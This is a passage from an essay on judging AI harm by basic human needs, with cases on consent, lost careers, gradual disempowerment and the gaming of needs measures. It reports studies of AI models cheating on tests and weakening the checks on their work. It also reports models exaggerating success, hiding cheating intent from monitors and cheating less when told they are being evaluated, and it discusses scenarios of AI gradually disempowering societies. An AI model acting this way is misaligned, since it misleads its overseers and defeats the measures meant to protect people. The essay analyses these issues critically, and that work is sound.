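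Consent matters less when there are signs that illness is driving the choice. If the man mentions that he is being treated for anorexia, the chatbot should decline to plan the fast and encourage him to talk to his doctor. Usually the chatbot won't have this information. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 people who ask for such a plan have an eating disorder. Refusing everyone would overrule the other 950. Asking everyone about their medical history first would overrule far fewer, although some of the 50 would lie.

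Suppose a climber wants help with a winter route on which one attempt in fifty ends in death. Physical security is on most lists of needs and mountaineering isn't, so a chatbot that ranked needs above wants would discourage her from climbing, just as it would steer Griffin's scholars toward the gym. It would do better to give her the avalanche forecast and suggest a time by which she should turn back, since refusing might only make the climb more dangerous. If she is a guide and asks for a brochure that hides the avalanche risk from her clients, the chatbot should refuse, because the clients' safety is at stake and they can't consent to a risk she is concealing.

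Giving away all one's savings is a harder case. A 58-year-old woman tells an AI agent with access to her bank account to send all $80,000 of her savings to a famine charity. Economic security is one of Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs. The man can end his fast on any day, at least in its early stages, but she probably can't get her money back. Protecting her options gives no clear answer, because the transfer would remove many of her future options and blocking it would remove the one she wants now. Refusal also has more effect here than in the other cases, because the man can fast without a chatbot, but if the agent is her only practical way into the account, she can't move her money without it.

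The agent could point out that she would have nothing left for rent, suggest that she keep six months' expenses, and ask her to confirm the next day. If she does, it should send the money. The delay is slightly paternalistic, but it does her very little harm. If a stranger phoned her that morning with the charity's account number, checking the number isn't paternalistic at all, because she wants the money to feed hungry people. If the savings also pay for her disabled son's care, the agent has to consider his needs too, and he hasn't agreed to give anything away.

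Using needs to judge harm to the son or the guide's clients is very different from using them to overrule the woman or the climber. The mother in the food case never chose to lose her payments, so a regulator who records her hunger as a grave harm doesn't override any choice of hers. She can still object that the list ranks hunger above the letter accusing her of fraud. The regulator could partly address this objection by using the list only to establish that the harm was grave, recording the false accusation separately, and letting her say what would put things right.

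If the man who fasted ends up in hospital, a regulator should look at what the chatbot told him as well as how long he went without food. If it told him that 21 days on water was safe, it helped cause the harm. If it warned him accurately and he was well enough to decide for himself, his need for food went unmet, but the chatbot didn't harm him by helping.

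## What a list of needs leaves out

A list of needs can also cover too little. Someone can suffer a large loss without falling below any threshold, or lose something that no theorist has listed. People can have every need met while someone else still has unchecked power over them. Theorists wrote their lists for human beings, so the lists leave out animals. Each gap needs a different fix, since raising a threshold, for example, would not extend the list to animals.

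### A lost career start

Suppose a 23-year-old who trained as a programmer applies for two hundred jobs, gets none of them and goes to work in a garden centre. She lives with her parents, eats well and is in good health. As a programmer she would have earned $15,000 more in the first year, and the gap would have closed steadily over ten years, so she loses about $75,000 in pay.

Losses of this kind may be common in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three grew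 by about 10 percent. The exposed groups now employ about 19 percent fewer young workers than they would have if they had kept pace with the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the change has not come through lower base pay.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present this as a description, not as proof of what AI has done. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for how many graduates each occupation employs halves the difference to about 9 points, and the 95 percent confidence interval then just includes zero. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT. The 19 percent could also be an overestimate because people who failed to get exposed jobs may have taken less exposed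 ones, raising the growth rate used for comparison. But the losses are largest where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were responsible. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the US and Britain.

Even if AI did deprive the programmer of her career start, this would not count as a grave harm under any of the four main lists, because she is healthy, secure and in work. This seems right, because a threshold high enough to include her would put her in the same class as a family that goes seven weeks without enough food. But a standard with only one threshold then gives no weight to her $75,000 loss, just as it gives none to ten minutes in a queue.

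When two hundred firms all fail to hire a woman for her first job, together they leave her nowhere to learn. The needs-based definition of harm that McLeod and colleagues propose might cover her case, because many people develop the power to earn a living in a first job. But the definition doesn't count a mere failure to help as harm, and each firm could say that it only failed to hire her.

It is also hard to identify who has suffered the loss. Of every 1,000 young workers in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed groups. That number has since fallen to about 507, but would have risen to 627 if it had grown at the pace of the other occupations. About 120 jobs are therefore missing for every 1,000 young workers in the original sample, and nobody knows which applicants would have got them. A regulator could record a loss to the age group but could not tell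 the programmer whether she is among those affected.

### Inequality above the threshold

Sen worried that attention to minimum requirements would soften people's opposition to inequality, and the same worry applies to using a list of needs as a standard of AI harm. Suppose AI doubles the incomes of the richest tenth of a country and leaves everyone else's unchanged. If nobody falls below a threshold, a regulator who looks only for unmet needs will record no harm.

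*Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* offers two replies. The first is that meeting everyone's basic needs may require redistribution from rich to poor, which is true but justifies reducing inequality only until everyone has enough. The second is that what people need for a decent life depends partly on the standard of living around them, which is why governments often define poverty as an income below some percentage of the median.

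How much the second reply helps depends on who gets richer. Suppose the median income is $40,000 and the poverty line is 60 percent of that, or $24,000. If AI raises the median to $50,000, the line rises to $30,000. A garden-centre worker on $28,000 then counts as poor, even though her pay hasn't changed. Counting her may be right, since her better-paid neighbours can push up her rent and her town may stop running buses once most people have cars. But if only the richest tenth gain, the median stays at $40,000 and the poverty line stays at $24,000.

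A relative poverty line also falls when median income falls. If AI displaces so many workers that the median drops to $30,000, the line drops to $18,000, and someone living on $20,000 stops counting as poor because other people have become poorer. The thresholds in a harm standard therefore shouldn't fall during a slump that AI may have caused. They could be fixed at their level before the system came into use and raised later if living standards rise.

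Gough's *Sufficiency as a Value Standard* goes further than most theories of need by setting a ceiling on consumption as well as a floor. Needs define the floor, and planetary boundaries, the limits of what the natural environment can bear, define the ceiling. The ceiling gives a reason to object to some of what rich people consume. It is less useful against concentrated ownership, because someone could consume little enough to stay under it and still own most of the country's data centres. A regulator who cares about concentrated ownership has to measure it separately.

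### Things that matter only to some people

Suppose a small congregation keeps the only recordings of its old hymns on a video site, and the site's moderation software deletes them by mistake. The members are still healthy, and they can still meet, pray and teach their children, so they keep their autonomy and freedom of conscience. A universal list of needs could never include the recordings, since almost nobody else needs them.

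Des Gasper made a related complaint about Doyal and Gough's theory. According to Gough, Gasper objected that focusing only on health and autonomy leaves out parts of life, such as religion, that people can do without and still take part in society. A longer list wouldn't fully solve this, because even if it included religion, it couldn't include the particular hymns that this congregation lost.

Braybrooke distinguishes "course-of-life" needs, which people in a society typically have over their lives, from "adventitious" needs, which come with a particular project or activity. A harm standard could leave adventitious needs off the list and let people name them when they complain. The congregation would explain what the recordings were for, and the regulator would ask how well anything could replace them. A deleted playlist of popular songs would fail this test because its owner could rebuild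 it. Theorists wouldn't have to predict what every group of people will care about, or weigh the recordings against food when deciding what to list.

Other goods belong to a whole community. Suppose a town's only newspaper closes because people read a chatbot's summaries of its articles instead of buying it. No reader falls below a threshold, and most may not notice the difference for a year or two. But no reporter covers council meetings any more, and the chatbot has no local articles left to summarise. Complaints are a poor way to find such losses, because no single reader has lost much.

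Doyal and Gough recognise that individuals depend on things that only groups can have. They name four preconditions for any society's survival: production, reproduction, the transmission of culture and political authority. Gough separates these from needs because he considers needs to be attributes of individuals. That makes the list clearer, but an inspector who works through it one person at a time will never check the preconditions.

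### The well-kept captive

McLeod and colleagues consider a zoo jaguar harmed. It probably eats meat more regularly than a wild jaguar, but it can't hunt. Captivity also makes it depend on its keepers, who then have a duty to feed it, whereas nobody made the wild jaguar depend on its prey.

A list of needs can fairly easily explain why captivity harms a person. Suppose a rich man keeps his cook in a comfortable house with good food, a doctor and a library, and never lets her leave. Miller's list includes freedom of movement, which she lacks. Doyal and Gough would add that she can't take part in the life of her society.

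Now suppose he unlocks the door. She can work elsewhere, vote and travel, but he owns her home, pays her bills and could ruin her whenever he liked. He is fond of her and never does. If there is a real chance that he will change his mind, she lacks economic security. But if he is as reliable as a good pension fund, her needs are as secure as most people's. Her situation is still objectionable because she has to stay on good terms with him, and perhaps keep her opinions to herself, but neither of these is an unmet need.

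Some relations between people are wrong even when they have no effect on anyone's daily life. McLeod and colleagues give the example of a law that restricts where members of an ethnic group may travel. The law disrespects even those who would never have left their villages, but it doesn't harm them under the needs-based definition. An AI system that refused travel permits to the same group would wrong these villagers in the same way, so a regulator would need a rule about equal treatment that didn't require proof of loss.

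### Losing influence with every need met

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that whole societies could end up in something like the cook's position. At present, economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also just by being necessary, because a government that depends on its citizens' work, taxes and military service can't neglect them entirely. If AI systems take over most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can give them less attention.

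Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people remain prosperous, perhaps on a basic income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and the state can prevent protests before they start. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is very rich. The paper compares people in this position to cattle, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence".

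A needs standard would detect the harsher outcome only once people had unmet needs, and by then they might have lost the power to do much about it. The milder outcome could last for decades without a single unmet need, and the payments that kept needs met would be part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people live on money from the state, while the state relies on taxes from AI companies, the state gains economic leverage over people and they lose theirs over the state. Every household would still meet Doyal and Gough's standard for economic security, one of their eleven intermediate needs.

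Doyal and Gough's theory doesn't obviously cover relative disempowerment. Critical autonomy requires political freedom, but relatively disempowered people might still hold meetings, publish pamphlets and stand for office. They would therefore have political freedom if it means the freedom to try to change things. If it requires a reasonable chance of success, a single voter in a country of fifty million already lacks it. People would lose the power of a majority to get its way. They hold that power collectively, so it belongs with the theory's societal preconditions. But the precondition of political authority doesn't obviously cover the loss either, because a government run mostly by AI would still be an authority.

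Nussbaum's list includes political control over one's environment, which comes closer to covering a society's loss of influence over its institutions, because control means more than permission to take part. But Nussbaum lets each country set its own threshold, so a society losing that influence would have to use the same institutions to decide how much influence is enough.

McLeod and colleagues' definition would count part of the loss, because it covers people's ability to judge what is just. Citizens couldn't properly judge laws that AI systems wrote and no human could understand. But if honest AI advisers explained every law in plain language, people could be well informed about decisions they had no power to change. McLeod and colleagues discuss what people need to be free and equal citizens, which might include a real share in decisions, but their definition of harm uses only the needs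 of organisms and of persons.

It is uncertain how far any of this will happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. On this view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise, and fight over it, as they have with earlier technologies, and the result might be serious conflict rather than a quiet decline. This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the likely future. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI could also make resistance less effective, by giving the state better surveillance, and security forces that never refuse an order. Either way, people who mean to resist need to know that they are losing influence, and they couldn't learn this from a needs standard while they were still well fed.

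Measuring influence separately would fix this. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue for this even where AI systems do exactly what people intend, because the systems can also change what people intend. In their simulations, AI recommendations changed people's goals drastically even when the recommendations had ten to a hundred times less influence than other factors. They want designers to make preserving human agency a goal in its own right. They also think AI systems must increasingly do the evaluating, which is awkward because it would hand another decision to AI.

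Kulveit and colleagues suggest simpler indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the share of popular content that humans produce. These measure how much a society has delegated, but a society can delegate a great deal and still be able to take back control. It would be more direct to test whether it can. Suppose a city council votes to stop using its benefits software. The council is still in charge if it can bring back clerks and keep the payments going. But if it dismissed the clerks years ago and nobody else understands the files, it has lost control of the payments, even if every family in the city has enough to eat.

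### Animals and people not yet born

McLeod and colleagues apply their definition of harm to all organisms. Suppose the ventilation software in a poultry barn fails on a hot night and 20,000 hens suffocate. The heat harms the hens under this definition, but most of Doyal and Gough's needs, such as education and economic security, don't apply to hens. Nussbaum's list includes an entry on other species, but it concerns how people live with animals rather than what the animals need.

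Hens would need a list of their own, which might start with air, water, food and room to move. Someone would also have to decide which organisms get a list, since mowing a lawn harms the grass under the same definition. McLeod and colleagues find it plausible that people who farm or domesticate animals have a duty to meet those animals' needs that they don't have towards wild animals. If so, it would be reasonable to start with animals on farms run by AI systems.

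The same list of needs can cover both present and future people. In its summary of Gough's theory, the New Economics Foundation (2014) attributes the same basic needs to everyone, "at all times present and future". Sen recalls in the London Review of Books that the Brundtland Report of 1987 defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without making future generations less able to meet their own. Needs are easier to predict than wants, since people in 2080 will certainly need water. Lukas Meyer and Thomas Pölzler have proposed that people now owe later generations enough to meet their basic needs. The difficulty, as *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* notes, is to find a list rich enough to be useful that will still apply when technology and culture have changed.

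Choosing the baseline is harder. Suppose data centres slowly drain an aquifer, and in 2080 the region runs short of water. The data centres also brought in workers, and some of them married local people. Many of the people who are thirsty in 2080 would therefore never have been born without the data centres, so they aren't worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. A needs standard can avoid it by counting the pumping as harmful if it caused people to fall below a threshold, however those same people would otherwise have lived. The mother's food payments require a different rule, because judging them depends on a comparison with what she would otherwise have eaten.

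### A second rule for lesser harms

Defenders of a needs standard can reply that it was meant only to identify serious harm. This reply is fair for the programmer and the congregation. They have lost something important, but a standard that left them out could still work well if another rule covered them. The reply is much weaker for relative disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues consider an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls. It also fails for the hens and the people without water, whose losses are as grave as any on the list.

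A second rule for lesser harms would have to distinguish a lost career start from a wait in a queue. The size of the loss, how long it lasts and how easily the person can replace what they lost would all matter. The rule would have to let people report losses not listed in advance, as the congregation did. It would also have to accept evidence about groups, because the programmer can't prove that AI kept her from getting a particular job. The remedy could then also go to the group, for instance through paid training places for new graduates, without anyone having to show which of them would otherwise have found work.

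The rule would also have to prevent many lesser harms from outweighing a few grave ones, as they did in the case for the London ring roads. Giving extra weight to the neediest isn't enough. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes such a principle, defended by Roger Crisp, under which relieving enough people's minor headaches could still justify denying someone a kidney transplant. Crisp would therefore consider trivial needs only after serious ones, but admits that the key question is where to draw the line. A list of basic needs could supply that line for a harm standard.

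Applied strictly, this order of priority would sometimes be absurd. Suppose a job-matching service finds first jobs for 10,000 graduates a year, but an error in its records stops one family's food payments for a week. Strict priority would require closing the service if nothing else could prevent the error. It would be better to make the operator feed the family at once and correct the record, and only then count what the graduates have gained. This remedy works for hunger if somebody notices in time. If the error had stopped a patient's insulin and the patient had died, no later payment could undo the harm, and the jobs shouldn't count as compensation for the death.

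## How a needs standard can be gamed

An operator that has to feed every family its software wrongly cuts off can save money by making fewer mistakes or by keeping hungry families out of its records. A similar temptation exists wherever money, votes or penalties depend on a measure of need. A household can hide its refrigerator from an interviewer to look poorer. Officials can do more damage, because they can alter thousands of records or report a toilet that nobody uses. An AI system trained or scored on the measure may raise the score in ways no official would have thought of.

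### Colombia's score of 47

In the 1990s Colombia started a register of poor households, the Census of the Poor. Every family got a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, schooling, income and size. A family in a town qualified for subsidised health insurance if it scored 47 or less. Each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers, which gave local politicians some control over who qualified.

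*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) traces how some local officials used the formula for a program's eligibility score. At first, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews before mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the government gave local officials the formula. From 1998, many more families scored just below the eligibility line than just above it.

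In a working version of the study, Camacho and Conover (2010) describe a municipality that recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. These people came from different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Nationally, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them were below the line. The recorded scores mostly matched the recorded answers, so the cheating must usually have happened before anyone calculated the score, and an auditor who only checked the arithmetic would have missed it.

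Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more families poor, but it wouldn't have produced a sudden drop at a score of exactly 47. There is no such drop in independent household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, where nobody's benefits depended on their answers. The drop was larger where mayoral elections were close. There is weaker evidence that it was slightly smaller where newspapers had more readers or more community organisations could watch the mayor.

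Households seem to have cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding their possessions and even borrowing children for the interview.

Some of this cheating may have helped people in need. In 1993, people who scored 47 lived on about $49 a month each, compared with $36 for those who scored 25 or less and $682 for those above 75. A family that scored 49 was therefore probably much closer in income to the poorest families than to comfortable ones. But the budget was limited, and a mayor had more reason to favour supporters than the sick. The cheating also made the register less reliable as evidence. If a regulator had later used it to check whether a benefits system had left people below a threshold, about three million people would have looked poorer than they were.

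### Toilets in north India

In October 2014 the Indian government launched the Swachh Bharat Mission, a campaign to end open defecation within five years. FactChecker's *Is Rural India 100% Open Defecation Free?* counts more than 107 million new rural toilets. On 2 October 2019 the prime minister declared the goal met, on the basis that every household had access to a toilet.

People who have a toilet don't always use it. In late 2018, Gupta, Khalid and colleagues revisited villages in four states that they had surveyed in 2014 (*Changes in Open Defecation in Rural North India*, 2019). The share of households with a latrine had risen from 37 to 71 percent, and the share of people defecating in the open had fallen from 70 to 44 percent. But 23 percent of people with a latrine at home still defecated in the open, the same share as in 2014.

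Suppose a village of 100 people matches these averages. Seventy-one have a latrine at home, but about 16 of them still defecate in the open, as do nearly all of the other 29. An official who counts latrines will report that 29 people lack sanitation, when about 44 are going without it.

The progress was real, though smaller than the government claimed. Open defecation fell by more than six percentage points a year, compared with less than two in the decade before on a roughly comparable measure. New latrines account for almost all of the fall. According to The Quint, the ministry in charge told reporters that the study "grossly misleads the reader". The ministry said that national coverage had reached 98 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the study. The four states have over two-fifths of India's rural population, so if 71 percent of their households had latrines, national coverage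 could not have been much above 88 percent, even if every rural household in the other states had one.

Gupta and colleagues found more of the unused latrines because they asked about each person in a household. Scroll.in reports that 40 percent of households with a toilet had at least one member who defecated in the open. The MPI would miss many of these people because it scores whole households.

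*Swachh Bharat According to Local Officials* (2019), by several of the same researchers, describes the campaign as a top-down programme that often coerced villagers into building latrines and paid relatively little attention to whether they used them. Local officials threatened fines and sometimes withheld government benefits. If an official stopped a family's food ration until it built a latrine, the sanitation figures would improve while the family went hungry.

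### What happens to a need that nobody listed

The Colombian officials falsified records, while the Indian officials counted the wrong thing. A system that follows its instructions exactly can still do harm if the instructions leave out something people need.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about this. They imagine a person who uses a robot to improve the world but can describe only part of what matters. Their main assumptions are:

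- The person values several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is always better.
- Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them.
- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The robot's proxy, the score it tries to raise, depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of these.
- The robot keeps going until it has raised the proxy as far as it can.

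If the world then settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its minimum. Suppose the proxy covers food and shelter but not company, and people still have some company in the final state. The robot could take a little of it away, spend the freed resources on food and get a higher score, so this can't be the final state. This happens even if the robot isn't hostile to company, because company uses resources.

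Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this may not be a bad result, since the minimum could be tolerable. A further theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. For any utility level u, the set of feasible states that give the person at least u has to be compact, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or brings utility below u. At least one omitted attribute also has to be able to fall far enough.

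Suppose, for example, that a system has 12 units of resources to spend on one person's food, shelter and company. The value to her is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit spent on a need is worth less to her than the one before. The system could also spend units on output that the operator sells, which is worth nothing to her.

| Instruction | Food | Shelter | Company | Output | Value to her |
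|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split equally between the three needs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Maximise the value of food and shelter | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| At least 3 each of food and shelter, then maximise output | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 |
| At least 3 of all three needs, then maximise output | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.2 |

Suppose a list of basic needs includes food and shelter but omits company. A system that uses the list as a target gives a person plenty of food and shelter but no company. A system that uses it as a floor, a minimum it must not breach, protects her food and shelter but still gives her no company. She is worse off overall than under the target, because the system has no reason to give her more than the minimum of anything.

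A floor therefore protects only the needs it includes, and what happens to everything else depends on who uses the remaining resources and for what purpose. If she could use the other six units herself, the floor would still allow her to add one to food, one to shelter and four to company, and get the full value of 6. The problem in the third row arises because the floor is incomplete and the system maximises something she doesn't care about.

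Maximising an incomplete list can also help for a while before it does damage. Suppose she starts with 2 units of food, 2 of shelter and 8 of company, which is worth 5.7 to her. As the system moves resources from company to food and shelter, the value rises to 6.0, when she has 4 units of each, and then falls to 4.9. An inspector who visited halfway would find her better off and might tell the operator to continue.

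The theorem fits best when a system can move resources from one need to another. The matching software that stopped the mother's food payments can close accounts, but it can't move resources from her friendships to her meals. Software that runs a whole care home is a much better fit. If inspectors score the home on meals and room temperature, the software can raise the score by moving staff from sitting with residents to serving food and checking radiators.

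### What current models do with a score

A model is reward hacking when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing what the measure was meant to reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews evidence from the past two years. In one test published in 2025 by METR, an independent evaluator, a model cheated in 80 percent of runs, and adding "please do not cheat" to the prompt made no difference. In 2026 models have searched online for test answers, decoded answer keys and extracted hidden code. When developers block one route, models often look for another. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

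Rates vary greatly between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs agents through 25 scenarios, gives rates from 0.8 to 18.6 percent for four models from November 2026. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found rates from zero to 13.9 percent in an older set of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, warns that the rates depend on the task and the setup, so these two ranges can't be read as a trend. Rogero also finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often, though the models' methods have become more sophisticated.

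In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which gave eight models twenty programming tasks, more of the models tended to cheat on harder tasks. This is a bad sign for needs measures, because feeding a family is much harder than changing the entry that lists it as hungry. If an agency rewards an AI agent for reducing the number of hungry households in its database, the agent could send the food questionnaire mainly to families who reported eating well the month before.

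Most of the evidence comes from programming tests, so it can't show how often an agent would do this in a benefits office. But agents also cheat in real use. Rogero cites a study of coding sessions with real users by Transluce, a research lab. Agents in these sessions often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2 percent of the sessions included a severe case.

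Training on a measure is riskier than using it for an occasional audit, because a model that cheats successfully in training becomes more likely to cheat again. Rogero reports that when developers penalize cheating that a monitor finds in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions and keep cheating. An agency that wants to know whether its system leaves people hungry should therefore keep at least one measure of hunger out of the system's training.

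### No trade-offs between needs

The simplest remedy is to report each need separately, as Ravallion recommended for poverty measures. In India, this would have meant counting every benefit that officials withheld as a loss, no matter how many latrines the threat produced.

The rule does not protect needs outside the list. In the example with 12 units, separate scores for food and shelter would both look excellent even though the woman had no company.

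Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine a stronger rule, under which the system must leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. A higher score then always means the person is better off, provided the proxy values the listed attributes as she does. But the rule can also block improvements. If the woman starts with 2 units of food, 2 of shelter and 8 of company, the system can't change the 8, and the other 4 are already divided in the best way. Her wellbeing stays at 5.7 when it could have reached 6. It is also hard to tell a system to leave something alone if you can't say what it is.

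Their other suggestion is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. Someone picks the attributes that currently matter most, lets the robot improve them a little, then reassesses which matter most. In the example, food and shelter are the right choice at the start, and the person should stop the robot when all three needs are at four units. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to change its instructions. Someone also has to track how much company people have, even though it isn't in the proxy.

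### No poverty cutoff

Colombia's cutoff made it very profitable to falsify a family's score by a few points. Suppose the insurance was worth $200 a year. A family with a score of 49 got nothing, but an official could give it the whole $200 by taking three points off. If the government had instead paid $200 to families scoring 27 or less, and $5 less for each further point until the payment reached zero at 67, taking three points off would have gained the family only $15.

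A gradual scale weakens the temptation to game the score but extends it to everyone scoring between 27 and 67. It also works better for cash than for health insurance, because an operation can't be provided in part.

A harm standard isn't used to decide who qualifies for anything, so it can drop the poverty cutoff more easily than a welfare programme can. Counting every unmet need, whoever has it, would prevent the distortions that the cutoff caused in the village of five. But each need would still have its own threshold, so inspectors should also record how far people are from it and how far they have fallen.

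### Unannounced indicators

Officials in Colombia could aim for a score of 47 because they knew which answers would produce it. When the government began a new census in 2003, it changed the questionnaire and kept the formula secret. Secrecy makes it harder for officials to work out which answers to change, but families can still hide their possessions, and Camacho and Conover cite evidence that individuals manipulated the second census too.

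Secrecy is a serious problem when a score decides whether someone gets help, because a family can't challenge a calculation it can't see. A company also has a fair complaint if a regulator fines it under a rule it couldn't have known. It would be better to publish the needs and thresholds, and keep secret which cases inspectors will check, when they will check them, and what they will ask. Gray Swan does something similar by publishing its results and keeping its test items private.

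Inspections of AI systems may have to be hard for those systems to recognise. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs in an environment that tempted it to do so. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a regulator who announces a test could see only about a fifth of the cheating that happens in ordinary use.

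### Independent surveys

Independent surveys exposed the problem in Colombia and India. In Colombia they worked because the answers had no effect on anyone's benefits. If a government used the same surveys to decide who got insurance, people would have a reason to distort their answers in them too.

Even a survey with no formal consequences can be inaccurate if people expect some. Most of the villagers whom Gupta and colleagues interviewed knew of some form of coercion in their village, and some may have been afraid to admit that they didn't use a latrine, so the researchers think their figure of 44 percent is probably too low. Their estimate also ranges from 42 to 57 percent depending on how they weight the sample.

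National surveys mostly miss the mistakes of a single benefits system, but a regulator can catch them by sampling the system's own decisions. Suppose the matching software closes 50,000 accounts a year, 5,000 of them wrongly. A random sample of 500 closures would include about 50 of the mistakes. Interviewers could visit the sampled homes and ask each person what they had eaten. The regulator has to draw the sample from a complete record that neither the agency nor its software can edit, or the sample may leave out the hungriest families.

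### Testimony from the people affected

A survey covers only what somebody thought to ask about. People describing what happened in their own words may mention a loss that isn't on any list, so testimony is the most useful of these remedies for the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The AI system's own account is a poor substitute for their testimony. In some of peralice's runs, the numbers Fable 5.2 gave when describing its solution differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

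Testimony is a bad basis for counting, because people who expect nothing from an agency rarely complain to it, and people who expect compensation may exaggerate. A family that would borrow a child to get health insurance might also falsely report missed meals. Inspectors should treat testimony as a reason to investigate, and protect witnesses from anyone who can stop their payments.

In the care home, a resident might tell an inspector in private that the food is better than last year but nobody sits with her any more. The inspector can check this against the staff rota and, if it is true, add time with residents to the next inspection.

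## Needs compared with capabilities, rights and preferences

A care home can game a score for meals, and it could similarly game a score for residents' freedom or satisfaction. The risk of gaming is therefore a poor reason to replace one kind of harm standard with another. It makes more sense to compare them on five questions that any standard must settle: which losses count, how large they must be, what to compare them with, when to attribute them to a system, and who decides. Researchers have proposed standards for AI based on needs, capabilities, rights and preferences. Most of these proposals are meant to guide the design of AI systems, so they understandably leave some of a regulator's questions open.

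### Needs without a list, and a list without individuals

In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Watkins and Human (2022) observe that prominent advocates of AI want it to serve human needs, although there is no agreed definition of needs. They call for well-defined, measurable needs, so that developers can aim for something besides what customers will buy. They also warn that the word "need" is powerful because it rules out alternatives. Someone who says "I need coffee," for example, has ruled out tea. Likewise, an AI system that determines what a patient needs has much more power than one that offers the patient options.

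Watkins and Human leave lists of needs to later debate. In a longer companion paper, Human and Watkins (2022) write, "We do not propose answers." They add that measuring needs doesn't require numbers, since interviews and other qualitative methods also count. This is reasonable advice for a design team, but it doesn't give a regulator a threshold for harm.

Their definitions of need are also too broad. The shorter paper favours defining needs as gaps between desired accomplishments and current achievements. A man who owns a dinghy and desires a yacht has such a gap, so this definition counts his want as a need. The companion paper has a better definition, that a need is something necessary for the well-being or functioning of a system, but a "system" can be an organisation or a society as well as a person. The agency that stopped the mother's food payments could say that it needed to stay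 within its budget. Watkins and Human want developers to balance needs at all these levels, but a harm standard has to prevent the agency's needs from cancelling out the mother's.

*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou and Green, 2023) lists five values: survival, sustainable intergenerational existence, society, education and truth. Hou and Green derive the other four from survival. People die, so humanity lasts only if each generation has children and leaves them a habitable environment. Nobody survives alone, so people need society. Experts die, so the young need education, and education works only if enough of what people teach is true. Hou and Green argue that it would be absurd to value the opposite of any of these, because humanity would die out and nobody would be left to value anything.

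This may not be absurd. Someone who thinks life contains too much suffering might want a future with nobody in it, and they could be badly wrong without contradicting themselves. The argument is also about groups, which is a bigger problem for a harm standard. Humanity survived for most of its history with frequent hunger and hardly any schools, so avoiding extinction requires far less than feeding every family. Hou and Green place the United Nations goal of ending hunger under survival and say that a more generous reading of the five values could support individual flourishing, but the argument from extinction doesn't justify that reading.

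The list is more useful for shared losses. The town that lost its only newspaper, for example, lost a source of truth. Hou and Green suggest defining a "harmless" language model as one that doesn't threaten any of the five values. They accept that developers would first have to turn the values into much more specific rules.

### Capabilities as a formal model

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the ideas of Sen and Nussbaum into mathematics. In their model, a person's functionings depend on four things:

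- *x*, the person's resources, such as money, a house or information
- *c*, personal characteristics, such as eyesight or the ability to read
- *s*, conditions in the society, such as libraries, roads and social norms
- *f*, the way the person chooses to use the resources

Together these give *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), where *b* describes everything the person does and is. A woman with strong legs can use a two-storey house as safe shelter. When her legs weaken, *c* changes, and the same house no longer keeps her safe. The set *Q* contains every *b* she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them.

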